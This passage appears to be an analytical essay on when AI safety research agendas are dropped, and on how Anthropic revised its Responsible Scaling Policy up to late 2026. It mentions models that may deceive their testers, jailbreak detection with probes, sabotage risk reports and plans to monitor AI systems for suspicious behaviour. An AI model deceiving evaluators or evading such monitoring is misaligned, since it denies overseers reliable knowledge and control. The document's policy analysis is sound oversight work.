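The agenda's website, *Developmental Interpretability*, lists new papers from January 2026. *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, an entry in a survey of the field, puts the number of full-time researchers on this kind of work at between 10 and 50. Daniel Murfet, whose group at the University of Melbourne has worked with Timaeus from the start, now also writes for the organisation Resolution. Resolution aims either to speed up progress towards reliable alignment (AI systems that dependably do what people intend) or to find evidence of what stands in the way.

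### A plan that depends on how hard the problem is

Anthropic also set out to learn whether the problem can be solved. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing training methods are nearly good enough, and the company might shift towards helping policymakers with AI's effects on society. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but a large research effort can prevent it, so the company would look for safe ways to train powerful systems and spread those methods. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control AI that is much more capable than people. Anthropic would then collect the evidence for this and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building such systems. If the problem were nearly that hard, the response might be to halt AI progress while safety research caught up.

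Anthropic said what strategy it would follow in each scenario, but not what evidence would convince it that it was in that scenario. It wrote that failing to develop better safety techniques would be a key sign of the pessimistic scenario, but did not say how many failures it would take, or over how long. It also warned that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot, and that a pessimistic scenario could look like an optimistic one until very powerful AI exists. For example, a model that behaves well in every test may be safe or may be deceiving its testers.

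Anthropic hoped to tell those two cases apart with mechanistic interpretability, which it called a "big, risky bet". Its main way of finding out which scenario it is in may therefore fail. If the tools never worked well enough, Anthropic could not rule out the pessimistic scenario, so by its own account it should keep acting as if that scenario might be true until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. This default is the most useful part of the plan, since it puts the burden of proof on the optimists. But Anthropic did not say what it would refrain from doing under this assumption, and it has since built increasingly capable models.

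For individual lines of research, Anthropic promised to "change directions if we see evidence that other work is more promising". This is a trigger for revision, but the company decides what counts as evidence and how much is enough. Its firmest promise was to publish commitments tying the development of more capable models to safety standards, which led to its Responsible Scaling Policy later that year.

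*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, instead lists the assumptions behind its plan, including that developers will keep using today's basic methods and that AI abilities will not leap ahead without a large increase in inputs such as computing power. A revision trigger is easier to build on an assumption like the second than on a scenario because people already measure the trends involved, though someone still has to decide how big a leap would count.

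### A deadline that never came due

Superalignment had the clearest deadline of the six. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team that would have four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI far smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned first to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, and then to run it on a very large scale.

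OpenAI also said that solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety community that the team had solved it. If the team fell short, OpenAI hoped its findings would help everyone plan appropriately. It did not promise to delay or stop any of its own work if the problem was still unsolved in July 2027.

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups, so nobody will learn how it would have treated that deadline. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. The research itself had not gone badly. In the team's best-known experiment, GPT-4 learned language tasks from the error-prone answers of GPT-2, a much weaker model, and performed at about the level of GPT-3.5. People trying to supervise AI smarter than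 themselves would be in GPT-2's position, so the result was mildly encouraging.

The agenda ended for lack of people and resources, so a criterion based on research results would not have helped. OpenAI's computing promise could have served as a criterion, since the company could measure the team's share of computing every month. If OpenAI had also agreed to publish that share each quarter, outsiders might have known the agenda was in trouble well before its leaders resigned.

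### Stopping between payments

ARIA changed course because of evidence it had not planned to collect. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, the first director of the agency's £59 million programme, proposed a "gatekeeper" for AI. Experts would use AI tools to build a mathematical model of, say, a power grid, and to define exactly what counts as harm. Another AI system would search for a proof that the system controlling the grid keeps the probability of harm below a set limit, which is one in 10,000 in one of Dalrymple's examples. Nobody would switch the controller on until a simple, trusted program had checked the proof.

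Dalrymple divided the programme into three parts, each meant to disprove something that sceptics say:

- nobody can define precisely what it means for a system to be safe in the real world;
- even if somebody could, training AI to meet the definition would cost too much to be competitive;
- even if it were affordable, nobody would use the result.

A working demonstration would answer each sceptic's objections, but Dalrymple named no result that would count against the programme. If no demonstration appeared, he could always say that the work needed more time.

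Dalrymple attached numbers to the programme's most ambitious aim, which was for rival developers and governments to agree to use the most advanced AI only behind gatekeepers. He thought they might agree if they believed that making unrestricted AI safe would take less than 15 years and that they could meanwhile enjoy more than 5 per cent of its potential value. In a later version, he estimated that people at the time expected 30 years and 3 per cent, and hoped that a successful programme would change this to 13 years and 6 per cent. These beliefs would be hard to measure, and Dalrymple did not make funding depend on them.

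The agency released the money in stages, so it could easily stop part of the programme. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, it first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals for the machine learning work. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) then invited bids by 1 October 2025 for a single grant of £18 million, about 30 per cent of the programme's budget.

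Dalrymple describes what happened next in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He had come to think that the agency would probably select none of the applicants. Every leading model of the past 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, the evaluator the forecasters had chosen for one of their cruxes, showed the same. After four or five such models in a row, he considered it a trend. If it continued, ordinary commercial progress would soon supply many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop. When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple said it had not occurred to him that they could stop so close to the deadline, but he and the chief executive both agreed.

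Much like DARPA when it ended its nuclear rocket engine, ARIA stopped because the work was no longer worth the money, not because it had failed. Because the work was divided into phases, the agency had paid for only a few months of proposal writing and had not yet committed the £18 million. But the phases only gave it a chance to stop, and by Dalrymple's own account somebody else had to point that out. A written rule could have prompted the agency instead, for example by requiring it to ask before each large award whether industry was likely to produce the same thing within two years.

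ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, says that the agency also dropped a planned second round of projects in areas such as energy and supply chains, though existing projects would run to their scheduled end. It says that rapid progress falsified the hypothesis that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available. That is unusually direct for a funder, but the hypothesis was not one of the three claims Dalrymple had set out to test.

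In May 2026 his successor, Ammann, gave a second reason for the new direction, writing in *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. In November 2025 the agency had described its conviction in the programme's vision as unchanged, but Ammann turned from international agreement to making society more resilient. The programme now builds tools for checking AI-written software mathematically, starting with cybersecurity. In Lakatos's terms, ARIA has kept the hard core, a belief in mathematical guarantees, and replaced much of the protective belt around it.

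The people who decided to stop also lost fairly little by it. The £18 million moved to the programme's tool-building work, and Dalrymple later became its technical adviser. The applicants who had spent months on their proposals lost out.

### Losing to a simpler method

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. They hope each feature will match one recognisable idea, such as a question mark or a threat of violence.

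Google DeepMind's interpretability team once said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to study their basic properties. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reported a test that helped change its mind. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check the method against, so they looked for a practical task instead. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would one day help with ambitious goals, the method should already make possible something that simpler methods do not.

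Smith and colleagues chose the task of detecting users who want help with something harmful, even when the user disguises the request with a jailbreak, which is wording that gets around a model's safeguards. The simpler method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a weight and adds up the results. The rival version was limited to either one or a few dozen of the autoencoder's features. They expected it to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on coincidences in the training data.

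They trained both methods on 4,046 prompts, checked them on 1,014 similar ones, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Method | Prompts like those in training | Unfamiliar prompts |
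|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One autoencoder feature | Much worse, and could not fit even the training prompts | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team also applied a linear probe to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity. This lowered the probe's performance by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that the autoencoder discarded information the task needed.

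The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, which lost to the linear probe. One autoencoder feature had responded to question marks, which led Smith and colleagues to notice that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They corrected such flaws before the test, which also helped the linear probe. They thought they could plausibly have found the flaws without autoencoders, given more time.

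If the team had wanted to carry on, it could have dismissed the result on other grounds. On reflection, the team was no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should beat a linear probe on this task. "Harmful intent" might be too vague an idea to break down into a few features, which would suggest a basic problem with the method. Or the autoencoders might have missed the right features, which better training might fix. The test could not distinguish between these two explanations, which is Duhem's problem again.

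Instead they considered their result alongside other groups' findings. They called it disheartening but not enough by itself to justify a change of direction. Other groups had found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than simpler methods at removing knowledge from a model or steering its behaviour. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how early successes kept disappearing once the researchers built a stronger method to compare against. The researchers had "really wanted SAEs to win", so motivated reasoning is an unlikely explanation for the finding.

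Several weak results can together justify a decision that none of them could justify alone, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the team first gave sparse autoencoders a 50 per cent chance of being a major advance, and each disappointing result was twice as likely if they were not. Four independent disappointments would cut that chance to about 6 per cent. But these four were not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both of the probe studies, and a flaw in one study could recur in another. If the four provided only as much evidence as two independent results, the chance would still be 20 per cent.

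The Google DeepMind team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority "for the moment", and said it might return if somebody made significant progress on the core problems or found a particularly promising direction. It turned to other interpretability work, such as comparing versions of a model and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. Google DeepMind still released a large new set of autoencoders for outside researchers in December 2025, in line with the team's view that they remain useful for exploration.

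Later evidence has mostly supported the decision. The true features of real models are unknown, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial data whose features they knew. The autoencoders recovered 9 per cent of those features. Real models may differ from artificial data, but this result gives little reason to trust autoencoders on real models.

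Smith and colleagues had most of the parts of a good criterion but had not published one. They had an observable outcome and a demanding comparison, and had reasoned that a useful method should pass the test. They had not said what they would do if the method failed, beyond using the task to measure future progress. The only evidence that their reasoning came before the results is their own account.

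### What ended or changed the work?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute relied on its leaders' judgement alone to decide when to drop research. In December 2020, Malo Bourgon wrote on the institute's behalf that the research directions it had started in 2017 had largely failed, in the sense that neither its executive director, Nate Soares, nor its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in them to keep them as its main effort. The institute had kept most of that research private, so outsiders could not judge whether it was stopping too early or too late.

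In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) say that MIRI turned towards policy and communications in mid-2023 and announced the change publicly in early 2024. They want governments to build the means to halt advanced AI development, and they list about 400 research questions relevant to how governments should respond to advanced AI, including how an American national AI project could recognise that its own strategy had become too dangerous. MIRI does not appear to have published an account of how it would recognise the same thing about its technical programme.

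None of the advance conditions in the table stopped an agenda, and they would have been little help in predicting what happened. Negative results were the main reason for the change at Google DeepMind, and lost confidence was the main reason at MIRI. These were the two agendas with no stated condition. Superalignment ended because of staff departures and a shortage of computing power, and Safeguarded AI was redirected because of progress elsewhere in the industry.

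That is weak evidence against abandonment criteria, because nobody tried a complete one. The partial conditions had some effect where they fixed a time to decide. Because of the six-month date, Timaeus published a verdict that others could criticise, and ARIA's phases gave it a natural point at which to withhold money. Anthropic's scenarios and the list of ways developmental interpretability could fail had no set time for a decision, apart from the six-month update. Two cases are too few to prove that dates matter more than thresholds, but a date is the easiest part of a criterion to get right.

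The people who cut back their own agendas also had other work to move to, as did those at Project Foghorn and Evidence Action. Google DeepMind's researchers had other projects in the same team, and MIRI had a policy programme to build. Timaeus had one agenda and a few months of funding. Its favourable verdict may well have been correct, but readers have more reason to want an outside judge in such a case.

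### Agendas that leave no record

All six agendas belonged to organisations that publish a lot about themselves, and several of the accounts come from the people who made the decisions. Most research ends without a public announcement, when a student graduates, a grant runs out, or the only person who believed in an idea takes another job.

Public explanations could greatly overstate how often written criteria end agendas. Suppose that 40 agendas end, 10 because they met a written criterion for stopping and 30 because people drifted away. If researchers publicly explain nine of the first group but only three of the second, nine of the 12 explanations will cite a criterion, although criteria ended only a quarter of the agendas. Public explanations could also understate the role of criteria. A group that missed its own target might prefer that people forget about it, while a large laboratory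 can gain respect by publishing a negative result.

Surveys of the field could help fill the gap. The survey with the entry on developmental interpretability also records how each agenda is meant to reduce risk, some of the people involved, the critiques and the outputs. Anyone comparing its yearly editions could see which agendas have vanished and ask the researchers what happened. But the entry has no line for what would make the researchers stop. Adding one would take each group a few minutes a year, and readers could check old editions to see who had changed their answer.

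## What did Anthropic do as its thresholds came near?

Anthropic has documented its frontier safety policy much more fully than most research groups document their agendas. In September 2023 it published the Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out when it would hold back its models, and by July 2026 it had issued nine versions. It explains the changes in a log, so outsiders can compare each change with what Anthropic's models could do at the time.

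### The promise of 2023

The first version of Anthropic's policy was an if-then commitment. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. A model would need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards if it could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to act on its own. If a model reached a new level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay release.

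Staff had to test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, and at least every three months. The tests were supposed to include a safety buffer, so that a model would trigger the rule while still a sixfold increase in effective compute below the dangerous level. The policy had an observable, a threshold, a testing schedule and a consequence, but Anthropic judged its own compliance and its board could change the rules.

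At first, the escape clause let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's project that was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. The second version, in October 2024, broadened the clause. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without comparable ones, provided that it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act.

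The policy changed how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The company launched the model with ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make weapons, although it had not established that the model needed the safeguards. They were ready by then, so Anthropic could follow the policy without stopping work.

### What the revisions changed

The table draws on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and on the company's policy page. The directions are judgements about the effect of each change, and Anthropic would dispute some of them.

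| Date and version | Change | Direction | How near was the trigger? | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 (2.0) | Reaching the threshold for autonomous replication leads to more testing, not automatically to stronger safeguards | Looser | No model had reached it | At the level first chosen, these abilities would not require ASL-3 |
| October 2024 (2.0) | New threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research | Stricter | Not near | Such AI could advance faster than anyone could assess it |
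| October 2024 (2.0) | Full testing every six months instead of every three | Looser | Staff had just missed the three-month limit by three days | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests |
| March 2025 (2.1) | No duty to define the next level's tests before building models at the current level | Looser | Seven weeks before the first ASL-3 release | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
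| May 2025 (2.2) | ASL-3 security need not stop any sophisticated insider | Looser | Eight days before the standard took effect | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threats do not depend on theft |
| February 2026 (3.0) | No promise to hold models back regardless of rivals, but new duties to publish risk reports and safety goals | Looser on stopping, stricter on reporting | Two weeks after the company said the research threshold was getting harder to rule out | One developer cannot control the risk from the whole industry |
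| 2 April 2026 (3.1) | The research threshold refers to doubling the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Clarified, in favour of the more demanding reading | Models were close enough to make the question practical | Readers had found the wording ambiguous |
| 29 April 2026 (3.2) | Anthropic's oversight trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter | Not tied to a threshold | None stated |
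| July 2026 (3.4) | AI that merely keeps progress from slowing does not meet the research threshold | Looser | One week before the date covered by the next risk report | The threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement |

Most of the changes that loosened Anthropic's rules came shortly before or after the old wording became inconvenient. One would expect this timing if Anthropic were moving the goalposts, but people also discover that a rule is badly written when they first use it.

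The missed testing deadline shows how hard the two are to separate. After the policy's first year, Anthropic reported several small lapses. Staff had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and in one area the tests had not been designed to provide the sixfold buffer. The company judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better compliance tracking. Anthropic disclosed its own failures, which few of the medical journals in Goldacre's audit were willing to do, but it also extended the three-month deadline it had missed to six months.

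### Two revisions put to the test

The four questions for telling goalpost-moving from legitimate revision concern timing, disclosure, approval and whether the reason for the change would hold after the opposite result. Anthropic's demotion of the autonomous replication threshold does fairly well on them. Autonomous replication means an AI system copying itself, acquiring resources and surviving without human help. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original level mainly to have some threshold while it worked out what the threats were, and that it now thought that level too low to justify ASL-3 safeguards. That reason does not depend on its models' test results, and no model had crossed the threshold.

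Anthropic handled disclosure in a less orderly way. Before the new version came out, an outside critic complained that Anthropic was already treating the old threshold as only a "yellow line", although the written policy still tied ASL-3 to it. The critic thought the threshold might well be too low, but said the company should raise it officially rather than act as if it had done so. Anthropic amended the policy that October and added the threshold for AI research in the same version. The policy required the board to consult Anthropic's oversight trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, before approving the change. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so the board had to seek independent input, but the trust had no veto under the policy. On balance, the revision was legitimate, but Anthropic had started to apply it too early.

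The narrowing of the security standard in May 2025 does worse. ASL-3 had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, which doesn't require stealing the model, and that few employees could steal one anyway. Both points may be right, but they were just as true when the company rewrote the standard in October 2024, and it raised them only eight days before the standard was to take effect. If its security team had been confident of stopping a skilled employee, the company would have had little reason to remove the requirement. The best thing about the change is that Anthropic promptly disclosed it and its reasons. It still looks like goalpost-moving, but only on a modest scale, because the company kept the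 rest of the standard and put it into force.

### Karnofsky's case for version 3.0

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic dropped the central promise that it would not train or release a model without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky, who wrote about if-then commitments in 2024 and now works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity.

An if-then rule works well if tests show that a model is clearly below or clearly above a threshold. Karnofsky argued that there is a wide grey zone in between, where a company can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. By February 2026 Anthropic was in that zone for its AI research threshold. It had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report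 on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was close to what it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold.

Outside reviewers supported that description. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, but thought the company had not adequately supported that conclusion. The models had become too capable for most of the tests, so the judgement about what they could do rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

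Karnofsky also argues that a severe consequence distorts such judgements. If an honest "yes" would halt the company's main work, everyone involved is under pressure to find reasons for "no". Kunda's research on motivated reasoning suggests that this pressure affects judgement most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was here. The release of Claude Opus 4 is consistent with this. Anthropic chose the cautious option despite the uncertainty, but it had the safeguards ready and could release the model on schedule.

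He also argued that the company had set itself goals it could not reach alone, such as protecting its models from theft by the most capable states. A developer that made meeting such a goal a condition of carrying on would eventually have to stop while others continued. Anthropic's current policy calls this a collective action problem. If only careful developers pause, the least careful set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

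### What the critics say

One weakness in the argument about competition is that the competition was not new. Anthropic had rivals in 2023, and it had already written an escape clause for a rival that went ahead without safeguards. In version 3.4, it says that the situation it fears, with one developer pausing while others press on without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic could have waited until the clause applied, but it removed the commitment in advance, believing that this would benefit everyone. Rewriting a rule before an emergency can be reasonable, but a reader may doubt that Anthropic would have rewritten this one if its security work had been on course.

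Karnofsky expected some people to be upset. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought the company was making a commitment it could not back out of. Commenters replied that Anthropic's own staff had given them that impression by describing the policy as binding. This objection is serious even if the written terms were clear, because a commitment works by changing what other people expect, as in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example. People who joined or supported the company because they believed it would stop cannot now undo that choice.

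Anthropic could also have addressed the worry about pressure on staff by keeping the severe consequence and giving the decision to someone who would lose nothing from a halt, as clinical trials give interim results to an outside committee. Version 3.0 and later versions move partly in this direction by letting outside reviewers read the company's risk reports without most of the redactions and publish their opinions. But the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether the risk is acceptable. The board and the oversight trust must also approve if the company's case depends heavily on the claim that rivals would create the danger anyway.

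Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the company closely, is unconvinced by how the reports work in practice. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he praises the August 2026 edition for covering both the absolute risk and the risk that Anthropic adds to what others are doing. But he complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections in several places without changing the report's conclusions. He also notes that the trust had the power to request an outside review of the report and had not used it. If admitting a problem doesn't affect the decision, more honest admissions are worth less than Karnofsky's argument suggests.

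*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, gives a more mixed verdict. It identifies what Anthropic still promises to do regardless of its competitors' actions. The company will keep at least ASL-3 protections for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons. For models that could commit serious sabotage, it will publish details of their abilities and how it monitors them. At the threshold for automated research, it commits to pursuing goals it sets itself. The promises are therefore firmer where the company already has the safeguards than where it would need new ones.

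### A doubling of what?

The first test of the new arrangement was the threshold for automated research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. Nobody claims that the models can replace the whole staff, so the debate has been about whether AI has accelerated progress that much.

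In version 3.0, Anthropic described this as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers wondered whether doubling researchers' productivity would count, and in April the company said it would not. The original wording favours the company's reading, so this was a fair clarification, though Anthropic described it slightly differently in two places. It wrote on its policy page that the substance had not significantly changed, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to bring the definition closer to what it had intended.

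An example in the policy shows how much the two readings differ. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the pace means achieving two normal years' growth, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), in one year. If computing power still triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years. AI therefore has to make algorithmic progress three times as fast, not twice.

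Researchers' work has to speed up by even more than that. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which finding better algorithms depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments. If that computing power stays the same, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, Cotra puts the necessary increase at four to nine times, and perhaps ten by late 2026, because researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Both figures are rough, but on either one, Anthropic would have passed a threshold of doubled productivity long before it came near the other threshold.

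The July revision dealt with a different ambiguity, about which baseline to use when judging whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. Under version 3.4, progress has to be twice as fast as both the rate expected without AI and the fastest sustained rate of the past. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the increase. Suppose progress has been running at 10 points a year on some index, and would now fall to 5 without AI because good ideas are harder to find. If AI keeps it at 10, the pace is double what it would otherwise have been, but this does not count because progress is no faster than before. It would have to reach 20 points a year.

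Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of compounding self-improvement, and that steady progress might continue without speeding up. That point is reasonable, and it would apply however close the company was to the threshold. But the company was close, and the change made the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic made the change openly, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the new definition.

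### 1.97, or about 2

That report covered models in use on 15 July, a week after the revision took effect. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

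On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Using figures in the private report, it calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the researchers who had looked into the question, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold.

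No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to separate 1.97 from 2. This is another example of Karnofsky's grey zone, but it complicates his argument about pressure. By August, crossing the threshold no longer required Anthropic to stop anything, but the company was still tempted to stay on the safe side of it and chose public wording that put it there.

METR also ran a wider investigation, for which Anthropic gave it access to relevant staff and to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR concluded that between October 2025 and October 2026 the company's models had improved about twice as fast as over the previous twelve months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR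 but was not involved in the project, read the report alongside version 3.4 and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Outsiders cannot easily check this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is both a legitimate safety reason and a commercial one. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe what was missing, so readers at least know that an outside judge has seen the evidence. The 1.97 figure is known outside the company only because of this arrangement.

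### A determination in a prospectus

In the first version of the prospectus for selling its shares to the public, on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In the second version, on 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the third, on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner, who compared the three versions, noticed that the last one left out an earlier statement that no current model exceeded the threshold.

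The company based this determination on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what its current models had done. The day before, it had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged in the accompanying report, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because version 3.4 covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects.

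A good argument for acting on expectations is that evidence of faster progress arrives late, since the research behind a new model is finished by the time anyone can test it. The planners on the Thames also act on forecasts, but unlike Anthropic's forecasts, a tide gauge is public. Anthropic did not say in the prospectus which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR listed forecasts for future models among the things it was not allowed to discuss.

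The choice of document also matters, because companies can face lawsuits over misleading statements in a prospectus and so have a strong reason to disclose risks there that they might play down elsewhere. On 12 November, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, where the newest entry was the August risk report. Version 3.4 was still the current policy.

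Investors may also have welcomed the news. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, offers about 801 million new shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion. A company that says AI is doubling its pace of progress is both warning about a danger and advertising its product. Karnofsky assumed that a developer would always be under pressure to find a threshold uncrossed. Once crossing it no longer means stopping, a developer can instead be under pressure to declare it crossed, so the declaration is weaker evidence of candour than it first appears.

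The same filing describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body best placed to act as an independent judge. The trust can generally elect and remove the directors who will make up a majority of the board, while the founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. The board must also consult the trust about changes to the safety policy, so the trustees have real influence over future revisions if they choose to use it.

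### What the declaration set off

The second version of the policy required Anthropic to have adequate safeguards in place before it trained or released a model beyond such a threshold. Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold triggers a list of projects. The policy also makes more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do itself | What it recommends for every leading developer |
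|---|---|---|
| Outsiders steal a model or misuse it | Complete ambitious security research, and get better at finding weaknesses in its safeguards than the outside hackers it rewards for reporting them | Show that even attackers backed by leading states would gain little help in causing a catastrophe |
| Insiders misuse a model | Log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems | Show that even malicious employees with full access, up to the chief executive, would gain little help |
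| A model has dangerous goals | Assess its models systematically, using interpretability and hostile testing | Show that models do not have dangerous goals, or are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own |

The company's own plans mostly describe activities, whereas the recommendations call for results. Anthropic could complete everything in the middle column and still be unable to show that its models are safe, and the plans do not make further development depend on success. They are still worth having. The logs in particular would address a danger the company describes in its prospectus, that people may lose the ability to understand and control parts of its research.

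Two clauses could still oblige Anthropic to delay its models. One applies if Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will follow soon. The other applies if it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make a strong case that their models are safe. Anthropic would then have to match them. Both clauses require extensive knowledge of competitors, which Anthropic acknowledges it will often lack. OpenAI has described similar acceleration in its own research, so a clear lead would be difficult to establish.

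Anthropic may not even have to commission an outside review. The policy requires one when a heavily redacted risk report covers a highly capable model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. The company has declared the threshold met based on future models, but has said that its newest released model does not meet it. It could therefore argue that no existing model triggers the review. Risk reports must appear every three to six months, so the next is due by February 2027.

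Anthropic told investors that it was still assessing the data and the implications of the determination, and that further reports would follow. It announced no halt, whereas OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a Chinese news report on the 2 November filing, describes a statement that the company has no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight and understanding, even if that becomes technically possible. Anthropic was considering a policy change to preserve human control, which may lead to a firmer rule. Such a rule would be easier to check than a doubling of progress, because people can find out who approves a model's design more easily than they can measure the model's effect on the pace of research.

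### Goals the company grades itself

Most of what Anthropic now promises to do at the threshold depends on its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these goals "ambitious but achievable" and says they are not hard commitments. It grades its own progress, keeps old versions of the roadmap online and must report any goals it misses.

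The policy includes a rule against moving the goalposts. Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve it. The wording leaves room for failure, but few organisations acknowledge this temptation in writing. The log of changes also improves on ARPA-E's practice of altering milestones without recording why.

By April 2026, Anthropic had marked two goals as achieved: launching its ambitious security projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. These goals were easy to grade because they only required starting projects and writing a report, but meeting them gave little evidence of whether the company's models had become safer. Anthropic then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for carrying them out, which is an improvement.

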